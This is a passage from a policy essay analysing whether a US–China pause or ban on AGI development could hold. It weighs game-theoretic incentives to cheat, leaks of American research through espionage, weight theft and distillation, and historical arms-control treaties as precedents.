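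The teams in this model can't agree to stop, so they can use information only to race better. The inspections a ban would need are different, because an inspector who confirms that a rival has stopped gives the other side a reason to relax. The result is more troubling for a deal that slows the race without ending it, since each side might then learn from the inspectors exactly how close the other is to AGI.

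The model also assumes that a rival's victory is never worse than a disaster, and that a disaster is no worse than getting nothing. Restraint is stable in later models because the harm from a catastrophe can far exceed the value of victory.

### When secret cheating pays

Suppose a ban is in force and one country considers breaking it in secret. If inspectors don't catch it, it builds AGI. It then wins *W* with probability 1 − *r*, and loses *L* with probability *r* because it can't control what it built. Inspectors catch it with probability *d*, in which case the project stops and the country pays a penalty *P*. Complying is worth 0. Cheating pays if

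(1 − *d*)[(1 − *r*)*W* − *rL*] > *dP*

The part in square brackets is what an uncaught cheat expects to gain. If *W* is 10 and *L* is 100 (all numbers in this example are invented), the bracket equals 10 − 110*r*. It reaches zero when *r* is about 9%, and above that a cheat expects to lose even with no chance of being caught. If *r* is 5%, an uncaught cheat gains 4.5 on average. With a penalty of 5, a cheat then expects to lose once the chance of detection is above about 47%.

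| Chance of losing control (*r*) | Detection needed, penalty 1 | Penalty 5 | Penalty 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 64% | 31% |
| 5% | 82% | 47% | 18% |
| 8% | 55% | 19% | 6% |
| 10% | none | none | none |

A larger penalty can make up for poor detection, and a greater fear of AGI can make up for both poor detection and a small penalty. But each government decides whether to cheat based on its own estimate of *r*, so a reckless or overconfident government is the hardest to deter. The inspectors have to be good enough to deter the country that is most optimistic about controlling AGI, even if every other country is terrified of it.

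The model also leaves out the fear of being second. Suppose a government thinks that *r* is 10%, so that it would lose 1 on average by cheating. If nobody else is cheating, it complies. Now suppose that it would lose 20 by being second and that running its own project would remove that danger. If it sees a 5% chance that its rival is cheating, cheating looks as good as complying, and if it sees a higher chance, cheating looks better. Two governments that both consider AGI too dangerous to build could therefore build it in secret because each suspects the other.

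The calculation also leaves out the harm to countries that comply. With *r* at 5%, an uncaught cheat exposes each of them to an average loss of 5 from the danger alone, plus whatever the cheat might do to them if it wins. The cheat has no reason to count these losses, so the chance of detection that makes cheating unprofitable may be far too low to make the world safe. In the example, a 47% chance is enough to deter cheating, but a government that miscalculated and cheated anyway would more likely than not get away with it.

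Gan finds the same thing in a more elaborate model. With invented values, a country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from an undetected breakout of its own and 1.0 from an open race. The only penalty for being caught is that the race restarts. A 32% chance of catching a breakout in time is enough to deter it, but a country that tried anyway would succeed 68% of the time. The threat to restart the race must also be believable. It is in Gan's example, because a country that kept waiting after it caught its rival would get only 0.6. A government that feared AGI more than defeat might prefer to wait, and a rival that knew this could cheat more safely.

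A country might also leave the agreement openly and start racing. Detection doesn't help much then, because the violation is already public. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that the most stable agreement is the one that gives the first defector the smallest increase in its chance of winning. Agreements that rely on verification alone may do badly by this standard, since a country could keep all its chips, obey the rules for years, and then suddenly break them. This is a reason to halt development well short of AGI, as the MIRI draft would, because a country that broke out would have further to go, giving the others longer to respond.

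### Stopping alone

Politicians who oppose a halt often assume that only their own country would stop. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that there could be no moratorium on AI development without losing the competitive edge to China, according to the Chinese state-run *Global Times* (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). A one-sided halt would let the country behind overtake the leader, in six months by Scher and colleagues' guess or twelve in Gan's model.

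A leader that is overtaken during a pause can still finish first. In Gan's calculation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a three-year pause passes the leader after a year. Even though the leader suspects nothing and restarts only on schedule, it reaches the level of top human experts first, in month 40. The follower progresses mostly by copying, so it slows down once it is ahead and has to rely on its own research, which is only about an eighth as fast as the leader's.

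Relying on this result would be rash. Gan didn't measure how much the follower copies, but derived the figure from assumptions about how quickly the follower catches up. A follower that has as much compute as the leader, but is still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of twelve. The comforting result also holds only if a temporary lead is useless. A country that was ahead for a year or two might be able to use its AI to cripple the other's project, or at least threaten to.

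In the same model, by contrast, pacing lets the leader stay ahead with less than 1% of its compute, compared with 50% at full speed, because the leader only has to move faster than the follower's own research.

### Freezing both sides

Under a mutual halt, the leader doesn't have to worry about being overtaken unless the other side cheats. But the two countries would still want different things from the halt, and what they want depends on whether it ever ends. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that winning a race to AGI is worth 10, losing it is worth −10, and a catastrophe is worth −100 to both countries. The leader has an 80% chance of winning, and racing now carries a 5% chance of catastrophe. A pause would remove that danger and leave the leader's chance of winning unchanged, while a permanent ban would leave both countries at 0.

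| | Race now | Pause, then a safe race | Permanent ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.7 | 6 | 0 |
| Follower | −10.7 | −6 | 0 |

Both countries prefer the pause to an immediate race. The leader likes the pause best and the ban least, while the follower likes the ban best because it would probably lose a race. The leader would prefer a ban to racing only if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above about 6%.

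The temptation to cheat during a pause is also uneven, as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, show with a formal model. Each country either pauses to make its AI as safe as possible or races with a 15% chance of catastrophe. Somebody eventually builds superintelligence in either case. The paper asks how bad a catastrophe has to be, as a multiple of the value of winning safely, before each country prefers to pause. The table applies its formulas to a winner-takes-all contest in which both sides are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible:

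| Catastrophe must be at least this many times as bad as winning is good | Equal rivals | Leader with an 88% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses if the follower pauses | 1.6 | Pauses in any case |
| Follower pauses if the leader pauses | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Leader pauses even if the follower races | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| Follower pauses even if the leader races | 8.9 | 16.4 |

Equal rivals are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races, when a catastrophe is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as winning is good. Below that range both race, and above it each pauses whatever the other does. If one rival is clearly ahead, there is no stag hunt. Between 1.4 and 3.6 times, the leader pauses and the follower races, because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. Above 3.6 times, both pause.

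A multiple of 3.6 isn't very demanding if the catastrophe might be human extinction. But the paper's evidence that governments are coming to see the danger this way is rather thin, and two of the people who wrote it work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. The paper cites open letters, American polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI summit that year. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The paper also notes that its model treats each country as a single rational actor, while American presidents face an election every four years and may prefer whatever helps them win.

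### Whether China would accept second place

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China to get a mutual deal.

Public statements by people close to the Chinese government are consistent with this. Qi quotes Chinese experts who think that Americans on both sides of the debate over slowing AI down are trying to contain China and preserve American dominance. Thorbecke's (2026) *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another way to hold China back. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts a conversation in Beijing in which an American mentioned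 that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build toward nuclear coordination, and was told, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

*Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024) calls the AGI race suicidal and a "hopium war". If that is right, a country has little reason to object to second place. But Chinese leaders would have to be nearly certain of it to accept that. A government that sees a 10% chance of catastrophe still sees a 90% chance of living in a world that its rival dominates, so it will want to know who would be ahead when the pause ended.

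A better reply is that second place matters much less under a ban than under pacing. If both countries slow down by the same amount, the United States still gets to AGI first, only later. If neither ever builds AGI, second place means having somewhat worse versions of the AI that the ban permits. That is a real disadvantage for companies and armies, but China already lives with it. On this reasoning, Goldstein and Salib's objection is strongest against the milder proposals, which American AI companies prefer.

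A ban might preserve the American lead for decades. Under the MIRI draft's limits on training and chips, Chinese companies could not legally train models as good as the best existing American ones. Negotiators could instead set a ceiling at the American level and let China catch up to it, but then the United States would give up its lead in permitted AI as well as its chance to win the race. They could also give China access to the best existing American models, though it is hard to imagine Congress voting for that.

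Wagman suggests that Washington and Beijing negotiate over warning signs rather than speed. They would agree in advance on the signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, and on the development steps that each would slow or pause when the signs appeared. She thinks this is more realistic than a permanent global speed limit. The leader would normally reach each warning sign first and have to hold back while the follower caught up, so Beijing could hardly call the deal a plan to keep China in second place. Washington would have more to lose and might well refuse.

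## How leaked American research changes the calculation

In Gan's model, a rival six months behind a halted leader catches up in twelve months, mostly by copying what the leader has already discovered. Its own research is only about an eighth as fast as the leader's. The halt would barely slow a rival whose own research was nearly as fast as the leader's. The effect of an American halt on Chinese developers therefore depends on how American work reaches them and how much they rely on it.

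| Channel | What the rival gets | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Ideas, sometimes code | Probably a lot, but nobody has measured it |
| Staff who move | Ideas, and knowledge of what failed | Unknown |
| Espionage | Designs, documents, code | About two years for the Soviet atomic bomb |
| Theft of weights | A finished model | The whole gap between thief and victim |
| Distillation | Some skills of a finished model | Disputed |
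| Open-weight release | A finished model | All the work needed to get within a few months of the frontier |

### Publication, staff and open weights

Publication has probably transferred more American research than any other channel. Google researchers described the transformer in a public paper in 2017, and companies in China and elsewhere have built on it. American companies have since become more secretive. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, for example, left out the model's size and most details of its training.

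But a company that sells a model still reveals that such a model is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning model and explained little about its training. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon released a comparable open-weight model, R1, and published its method. R1 came out 130 days after the first proprietary model to reach its score, according to Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

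Staff who change employers take unwritten knowledge with them, including which experiments failed, which can save the new employer a great deal of computing time. Wu Yonghui, for instance, left Google after about 17 years and took charge of AI research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in 2025. Courts can punish people for taking documents, but they can't make anyone forget what they know.

An open-weight release gives everyone a finished model. In late 2026, these models spread mostly from China to other countries, because the best one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, comes from the Beijing company Moonshot. Hsiao (2026) points out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that American developers now build products on Chinese open models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scores lower than Kimi, so China's leading companies would probably learn little from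 it.

### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The secrets covered the design of Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer for training models. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, during this time he was discussing a senior job at one Chinese start-up and founding another. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He was still at Google in December 2023, when he downloaded the files to his own computer.

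A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood, although the evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", in words quoted by Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. In September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). The United States imposed sanctions on his business network in October, and he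 is appealing.

Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). If that is true, the theft saved China no time. The case is much better evidence that an insider can take secrets from a leading company for months and keep his job. It is also weak evidence about competent spies, who are less likely to end up in court.

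### Whether companies can protect their weights

Stolen weights would be worth far more than Ding's documents, because a thief with enough chips could run the model the same day. The weights are not especially hard to move. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over two hours.

In 2023 Meta gave researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and somebody posted them online within about a week. The leak required no espionage. Keeping weights inside the company is safer, but it is unclear how much safer. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of security. The highest level should stop the best-funded operations of the most capable states. They judged that no company could yet reach it, and that getting there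 would take years and government help. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new measures did not aim to stop the most sophisticated state attackers.

Companies have probably improved their security since then, but hackers' tools have improved too. It seems safest to assume that a great power could steal a particular model if it made that its top priority. That presumably applies to American spies and Chinese models too.

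Weights are easier to protect than research ideas in one way, because the files are so large. A company can limit how much data leaves its servers and raise the alarm when someone tries to send a terabyte. Those limits are less useful for protecting a new training method, which may fit on a single page. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered an internal OpenAI forum the year before and copied discussions of new technology, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models.

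### The dispute over distillation

In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong "teacher" model, keeps the best answers, and trains a weaker "student" model to produce similar ones. This doesn't require breaking into anything, and the developer can reuse a difficult answer indefinitely after paying for it once. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes how, in 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen further.

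Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and concluded that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for a lot of computing power. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on distillation too much would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and Federal Bureau of Investigation accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies wrote that the companies had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, since at least late 2024, and that distillation was "the core—not merely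 a supplement" of how they develop AI.

The companies allegedly hid the traffic behind resellers and proxies known as transfer stations, and switched automatically to another route when an American company blocked one. In some prompts, they asked a model to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. American companies usually hide that reasoning, which is especially useful for training. The agencies also objected that DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training leaves out the cost of data obtained this way.

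The agencies were more cautious about Beijing's role, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". A Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and The Next Web got no response from the six companies. According to Reuters, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique at private talks in Chengdu in July. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

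Distillation is standard and legal, and Chinese government documents encourage it without telling companies to use American models. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing systems. The Chinese defence is therefore a better answer to complaints about distillation in general than to complaints about proxies and false accounts.

The important question for a ban is how much time distillation saves, and the evidence on this is poor. The agencies say it makes development "significantly shorter", which is hard to convert into months. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was only one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their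 answer, since American officials want support for tighter controls and Chinese developers want credit for their work.

American companies have had limited success stopping the practice. The AI policy researcher Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April that companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that technical defences alone will not deter Chinese laboratories, because copying saves them so much money. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios was more hopeful, arguing in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as detection improved.

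The accusations also suggest that the six companies did not have the weights of Claude or GPT, because a company that had them would hardly need to buy millions of answers through proxies. An intelligence service could still have stolen weights without sharing them with the companies.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Raschka measures the lag of an open-weight model by counting the days since a public proprietary model first matched its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because a model's lag grows daily until a better one replaces it. Ergo was 177 days behind. Since the leading open model is Chinese and the leading proprietary ones are American, about three months is a reasonable estimate of the gap between the countries' public models.

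Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer figure is probably closer to the gap in general ability at that time. All of these comparisons leave out unreleased models. If American companies hold back more than Chinese ones do, the real gap is wider.

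### Soviet atomic espionage

The Soviet theft of American atomic secrets is the best-studied theft of a decisive technology. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, a younger physicist there, independently passed on information about the same design. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was essentially a copy of the American one.

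In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway cites estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, which implies that spying saved about two years. A committee of the US Congress had concluded in 1951 that it saved at least 18 months. Soviet physicists' parallel work on their own design strongly supports these figures. They tested that design in September 1951, and it was lighter than their copy of the American bomb and about twice as powerful.

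The Soviet programme took four years from the end of the war with stolen designs and would have taken perhaps six without them, going at about two-thirds of the speed. The spies could not supply uranium or factories, and the shortage of uranium did much to slow the programme. Some of the help was also public. The American government published an official account of the project, the Smyth Report, days after bombing Hiroshima, and the bombing itself had already shown physicists that the weapon worked.

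The comparison probably understates what theft could do in AI. The Soviet Union still had to build an industry to follow the bomb instructions Fuchs stole, whereas someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product.

### A lead that leaks

Suppose AI becomes dangerous 12 months past the current American frontier, and China is 3 months behind. (The 3 months is close to Raschka's figure, but the rest of the example is invented.) If both countries continue and China keeps pace by copying, the United States reaches the danger point in 12 months and China in 15.

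Now suppose the United States races twice as fast and reaches AGI in 6 months instead of 12. If China still copies each advance 3 months later, it reaches AGI in 9. The American lead is still 3 months, but both countries have lost 6 months in which to make AI safe. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to stay ahead of China by racing, since American research also speeds China up.

A supporter of racing could reply that the US should stop the leaks. That would help, but companies would have to vet staff, isolate teams from one another and sell less access to their best models, which would slow them down or lose them money. A three-month lead might also be enough to win if the first country to get AGI could quickly use it to pull away or to sabotage its rival, though this becomes less plausible as the lead gets shorter.

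If the United States halts, the result depends on China's speed alone. China has 15 months of progress to make at the current pace, so at half speed it needs 30 months:

| China's speed with nobody to copy | Months to the danger point | Delay caused by an American halt |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 15 | 0 |
| Two-thirds, as in the Soviet case | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| Half | 30 | 15 |
| One-eighth, the speed of the rival's own research in Gan's model | 120 | 105 |

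If China can go at full speed alone, the halt gives up the American lead and doesn't delay China by a day. At one-eighth, the United States could stop for years without needing anyone's agreement. (The table slightly overstates the delay. China could still copy the 3 months of work that the United States had already done. If it did this at full speed, it would arrive after 27 months rather than 30 in the half-speed case.)

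### A head start for a cheat

While a ban on both countries holds, American companies produce no new frontier models for a secret Chinese project to steal or distil, so the project loses its main source of help. If that halves its speed, inspectors have 30 months to find it instead of 15. A country that depends on copying is therefore a safer partner in a ban than one that doesn't.

But existing models don't disappear. If the secret project stole the best American model on the first day, it would have 12 months of progress left instead of 15, which at half speed would take 24 months rather than 30. If it instead stole an unreleased model six months more advanced, it would need only 12 months. The slower a secret project is on its own, the more time it saves with each month of progress it steals.

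A ban also gives thieves longer to succeed. In a race, a stolen model is out of date within months, and the thief has to steal another. Under a ban, the same files would still be among the most powerful in the world ten years later, perhaps guarded by companies that no longer made money from them. Scher and colleagues' draft would let people keep running existing models, so a cheat could keep distilling them, but distillation alone would be unlikely to produce models much more capable than those that existed when the ban began. Leaks of unreleased models, and of notes on promising methods that nobody has tried at full scale, are more dangerous.

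Governments could reduce the danger by deleting the most capable unreleased models when a ban began. Neither side could be sure that the other had kept no copy, but each would have fewer places to guard. A ban would also put many skilled researchers out of work, and a secret project could hire them. The United States, Europe and Japan faced a similar problem after the Soviet Union collapsed, and they paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research.

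### How fast China could go alone

A country that copied everything from the United States would stay a few months behind, but so would one that did its own research at the same speed and had started a little later or had fewer chips. China's steady lag therefore doesn't show how much it relies on leaked American research.

Events in the second half of 2026 came closer to testing whether Chinese progress depends on distillation. American companies strengthened their defences against it, and for about two months Chinese companies released only smaller, cheaper models. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes how critics took this as proof that Chinese progress had depended on distillation. In October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 55 on one index, ahead of all but one of the American models compared with it in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison,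 2026). 佘 considers this a direct counterexample to the critics, and notes that Moonshot had credited the previous Kimi model's gains to its own architecture.

That is some evidence of independent ability, but two months is a short time. Moonshot may have trained the model partly on answers it had collected earlier, and the proxies may have kept working despite the new defences. A company could also use both a new architecture and distilled data in the same model.

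The Soviet hydrogen bomb is a longer test of how much leaks matter. Fuchs had passed on early American ideas about it, but they were mostly wrong, and American scientists did not find a working design until 1951, after his arrest. The United States first tested that design in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested its own version in November 1955. Historians generally think that Soviet physicists worked out the main idea themselves, although some suspect that fallout from the American test gave them clues. The Soviet Union was three years behind, compared with four for the atomic bomb, which it had copied. By then it had far more experience and a working nuclear industry, and China's AI companies are now similarly experienced and established.

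China could probably manage at least half speed alone, and Gan's estimate of one-eighth looks much too low. This is a guess from thin evidence, and China's supply of chips could easily change it. If the guess is right, an American halt would delay China by no more than 15 months in the example, which is useful but far less than the decades a ban might need.

Models that American companies haven't released could provide a better test, because outsiders can't use them and so can't distil them. If a Chinese company matched the scores of such a model before any American company had released one as good, it would have done so without distillation. Unless theft was involved, that would suggest China was progressing at close to America's pace. If Chinese progress slowed whenever American companies stopped releasing better models, that would suggest it depended on them. Investigators could also ask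 what share of a Chinese model's training data came from American models, and how well the company's next model did without such data.

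## What arms control between rivals has achieved

Rival great powers have several times agreed to limit weapons they both wanted, and some of those agreements lasted for decades, but such agreements are rare. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, calculate that the interwar and Cold War arms races and the contest over Iraq's weapons account for almost 40% of the world's military spending in the past two centuries. How well the agreements worked depended heavily on how much each side could observe of the other.

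### The Washington Naval Treaty

By 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships faster than any of them could comfortably afford. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fixed the total tonnage of their largest warships in the ratio 5:5:3, with 1.75 each for France and Italy. It also limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns.

The treaty had no inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in a yard that spies and reporters could watch, and the British Admiralty thought it "clearly unnecessary" to inspect the number of ships or the size of their guns. The same governments failed to agree on limits for armies and aircraft. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, so only inspectors could have verified those limits, and Britain did not want inspectors to see how few weapons it had, which a First Lord of the Admiralty, quoted by Coe and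 Vaynman, called the "bareness of the cupboard".

Italy and Japan cheated a little by building cruisers heavier than the rules allowed. The ratio caused more trouble because many Japanese officers considered it a humiliation. In 1934 Japan demanded equality. The United States and Britain refused, so Japan gave two years' notice and left at the end of 1936. The next year it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, and hid the work behind screens. Its 18-inch guns were the largest on any battleship, and the Americans did not learn their true size until 1945. The Admiralty had been right that rivals would notice a new battleship, but it had overestimated their ability to measure its guns.

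Still, the treaty saved all five countries money for over a decade. It also counts against the claim that China would never accept second place in AI. Japan accepted a smaller navy than America's for fourteen years because it could not have won a shipbuilding race against the American economy, and it left the treaty when its politics changed. China's leaders, however, may feel much less need to accept second place.

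### The test moratorium and the 1963 treaty

In the autumn of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while their diplomats negotiated a permanent ban. They signed nothing, and no inspector could visit a test site. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States no longer felt bound, though it would give notice before it tested again.

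The pause held until 1961. That July, Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that tests would resume. He announced it publicly at the end of August, and the first bomb exploded on 1 September. The Soviet Union set off more than fifty bombs in about two months, including the most powerful ever tested. The United States had let its preparations lapse. It carried out some small underground tests within two weeks but did not begin a major series of atmospheric tests until April 1962.

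Nobody had made a binding promise, so this was not quite cheating, but it is the closest historical precedent for breakout from an AI pause. The Soviet Union had kept its teams ready and gained a lead of more than seven months. That lead did it little good because the American arsenal was far larger, but a seven-month lead in AGI could matter much more.

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Aircraft could collect radioactive dust from such tests, and instruments could detect them from thousands of kilometres away. Small underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to check suspicious tremors, but Khrushchev offered two or three. The three countries left underground tests out of the treaty and went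 on to carry out more than a thousand of them.

France and China refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, and China was still testing in the atmosphere in 1980. Some signatories cheated in minor ways, or were at least careless, when their underground explosions leaked radioactive gas across borders. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, which had frightened the public, but it hardly slowed the development of new weapons. A ban on AI that covered only very large data centres might have a similar result, with the race moving to smaller training runs and to research.

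### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and bars every other member from having them. In exchange, the others get help with nuclear power and a vague promise that the five will negotiate disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that civilian plants are not supplying material for bombs.

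The treaty needed inspectors because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a weapon. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, quote an American official who explained in 1967 that governments could often locate nuclear plants from outside but rarely find out what went on in them. Similarly, outsiders can often locate a data centre but rarely find out what it is being used for.

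Several members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty cheated. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and the inspectors discovered the programme's extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s.

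The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably the most successful of these agreements, and it required the least of the great powers. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to keep nuclear weapons from other countries while building tens of thousands for themselves. An equivalent deal for AI would let the United States and China keep their own frontier projects while stopping everyone else's. That would be easier to agree to than a ban, but the two most dangerous projects would continue.

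### The Biological Weapons Convention and Biopreparat

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, and the United States had destroyed its stocks by the end of 1972. Britain, which had also given up such weapons, proposed a treaty. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Soviet Union opposed the idea at first, but changed its position in 1971 and negotiated the final text with the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975. It forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it allows defensive research and does not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

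Nixon gave up little he wanted. His advisers thought that biological weapons added almost nothing to a nuclear arsenal and that poorer countries could easily copy them. At about the same time, the Soviet government decided to build a large programme around new biotechnology such as gene splicing, as Zilinskas (2016) describes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*.

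Much of the work went to Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that officially made vaccines and medicines. It did make some, which helped explain its laboratories and fermenters. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*, nearly 50 institutes and production plants worked on weapons under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture. The defence ministry had five more sites. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme. They bred antibiotic-resistant anthrax and plague bacteria and prepared smallpox for use as a weapon.

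One of the managers was Kanatzhan Alibekov, who later called himself Ken Alibek. In 1983 he took charge of an anthrax plant in Kazakhstan, and by 1987 it could make two tonnes a day, according to *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union*. The figure relies on Alibek's own account and probably describes the plant's wartime capacity, not its normal output.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which gave the outside world one strong clue to the Soviet biological weapons program. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government did not believe them, but some American scientists found the story plausible, and no outsiders could visit the plant to check. In the 1990s researchers finally mapped where the victims had been and showed that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

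Defectors eventually exposed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989. Margaret Thatcher and George Bush raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev because they did not want to weaken him, and in January 1991 British and American experts toured four of the sites while their hosts obstructed them. Soviet experts toured American sites that December. Alibek, who was among them and defected in 1992, later wrote that he had believed in a secret American programme until he saw the disused buildings.

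Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet biological weapons programme had existed since the Biological Weapons Convention began, and ordered it to stop. In 1993 Britain and the United States were still challenging Russia about continuing work, and Western experts had not been able to visit the defence ministry's sites when *Nuclear blindness* reviewed the evidence several years later. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes the programme's two leading historians, Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who call the present situation "ambiguous and unsatisfactory". Russia officially denies that the Soviet Union made biological weapons after signing the convention.

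The lack of inspections also kept the United States from proving its innocence. Soviet officials apparently increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed that the Americans were making one too, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The Americans were partly to blame, because in the late 1960s they had run a disinformation campaign implying that they had a secret programme.

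Biopreparat shows that a great power can sign a ban, break it on an enormous scale and keep most of the details secret for fifteen years. A secret AI project would need far fewer people, though it would also need chips and electricity. The Soviet Union never used its biological weapons in a war, and its rivals had nuclear weapons to deter it, so they came to no harm by complying. But a country that complied with an AGI ban while its rival broke it might have no comparable protection.

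### The 1987 missile treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles in under four years. These missiles travelled on trucks, often at night, so satellites could not count them reliably and the treaty needed inspectors.

The Americans had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials then rejected the idea too after considering what it would mean to have Soviet inspectors in American weapons factories. Under the final terms, inspectors were permanently stationed at the gate of only one factory in each country. A sensor at the Soviet factory could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

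Inspections ended in 2001, as planned. According to the United States, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile in about 2008. The United States publicly accused Russia of the violation in 2014, Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. Continued inspections might not have caught the violation, because the missile was made at a different factory from the one inspectors had monitored. The United States also left because China, which had never joined the treaty, by then had a large force of the missiles it banned.

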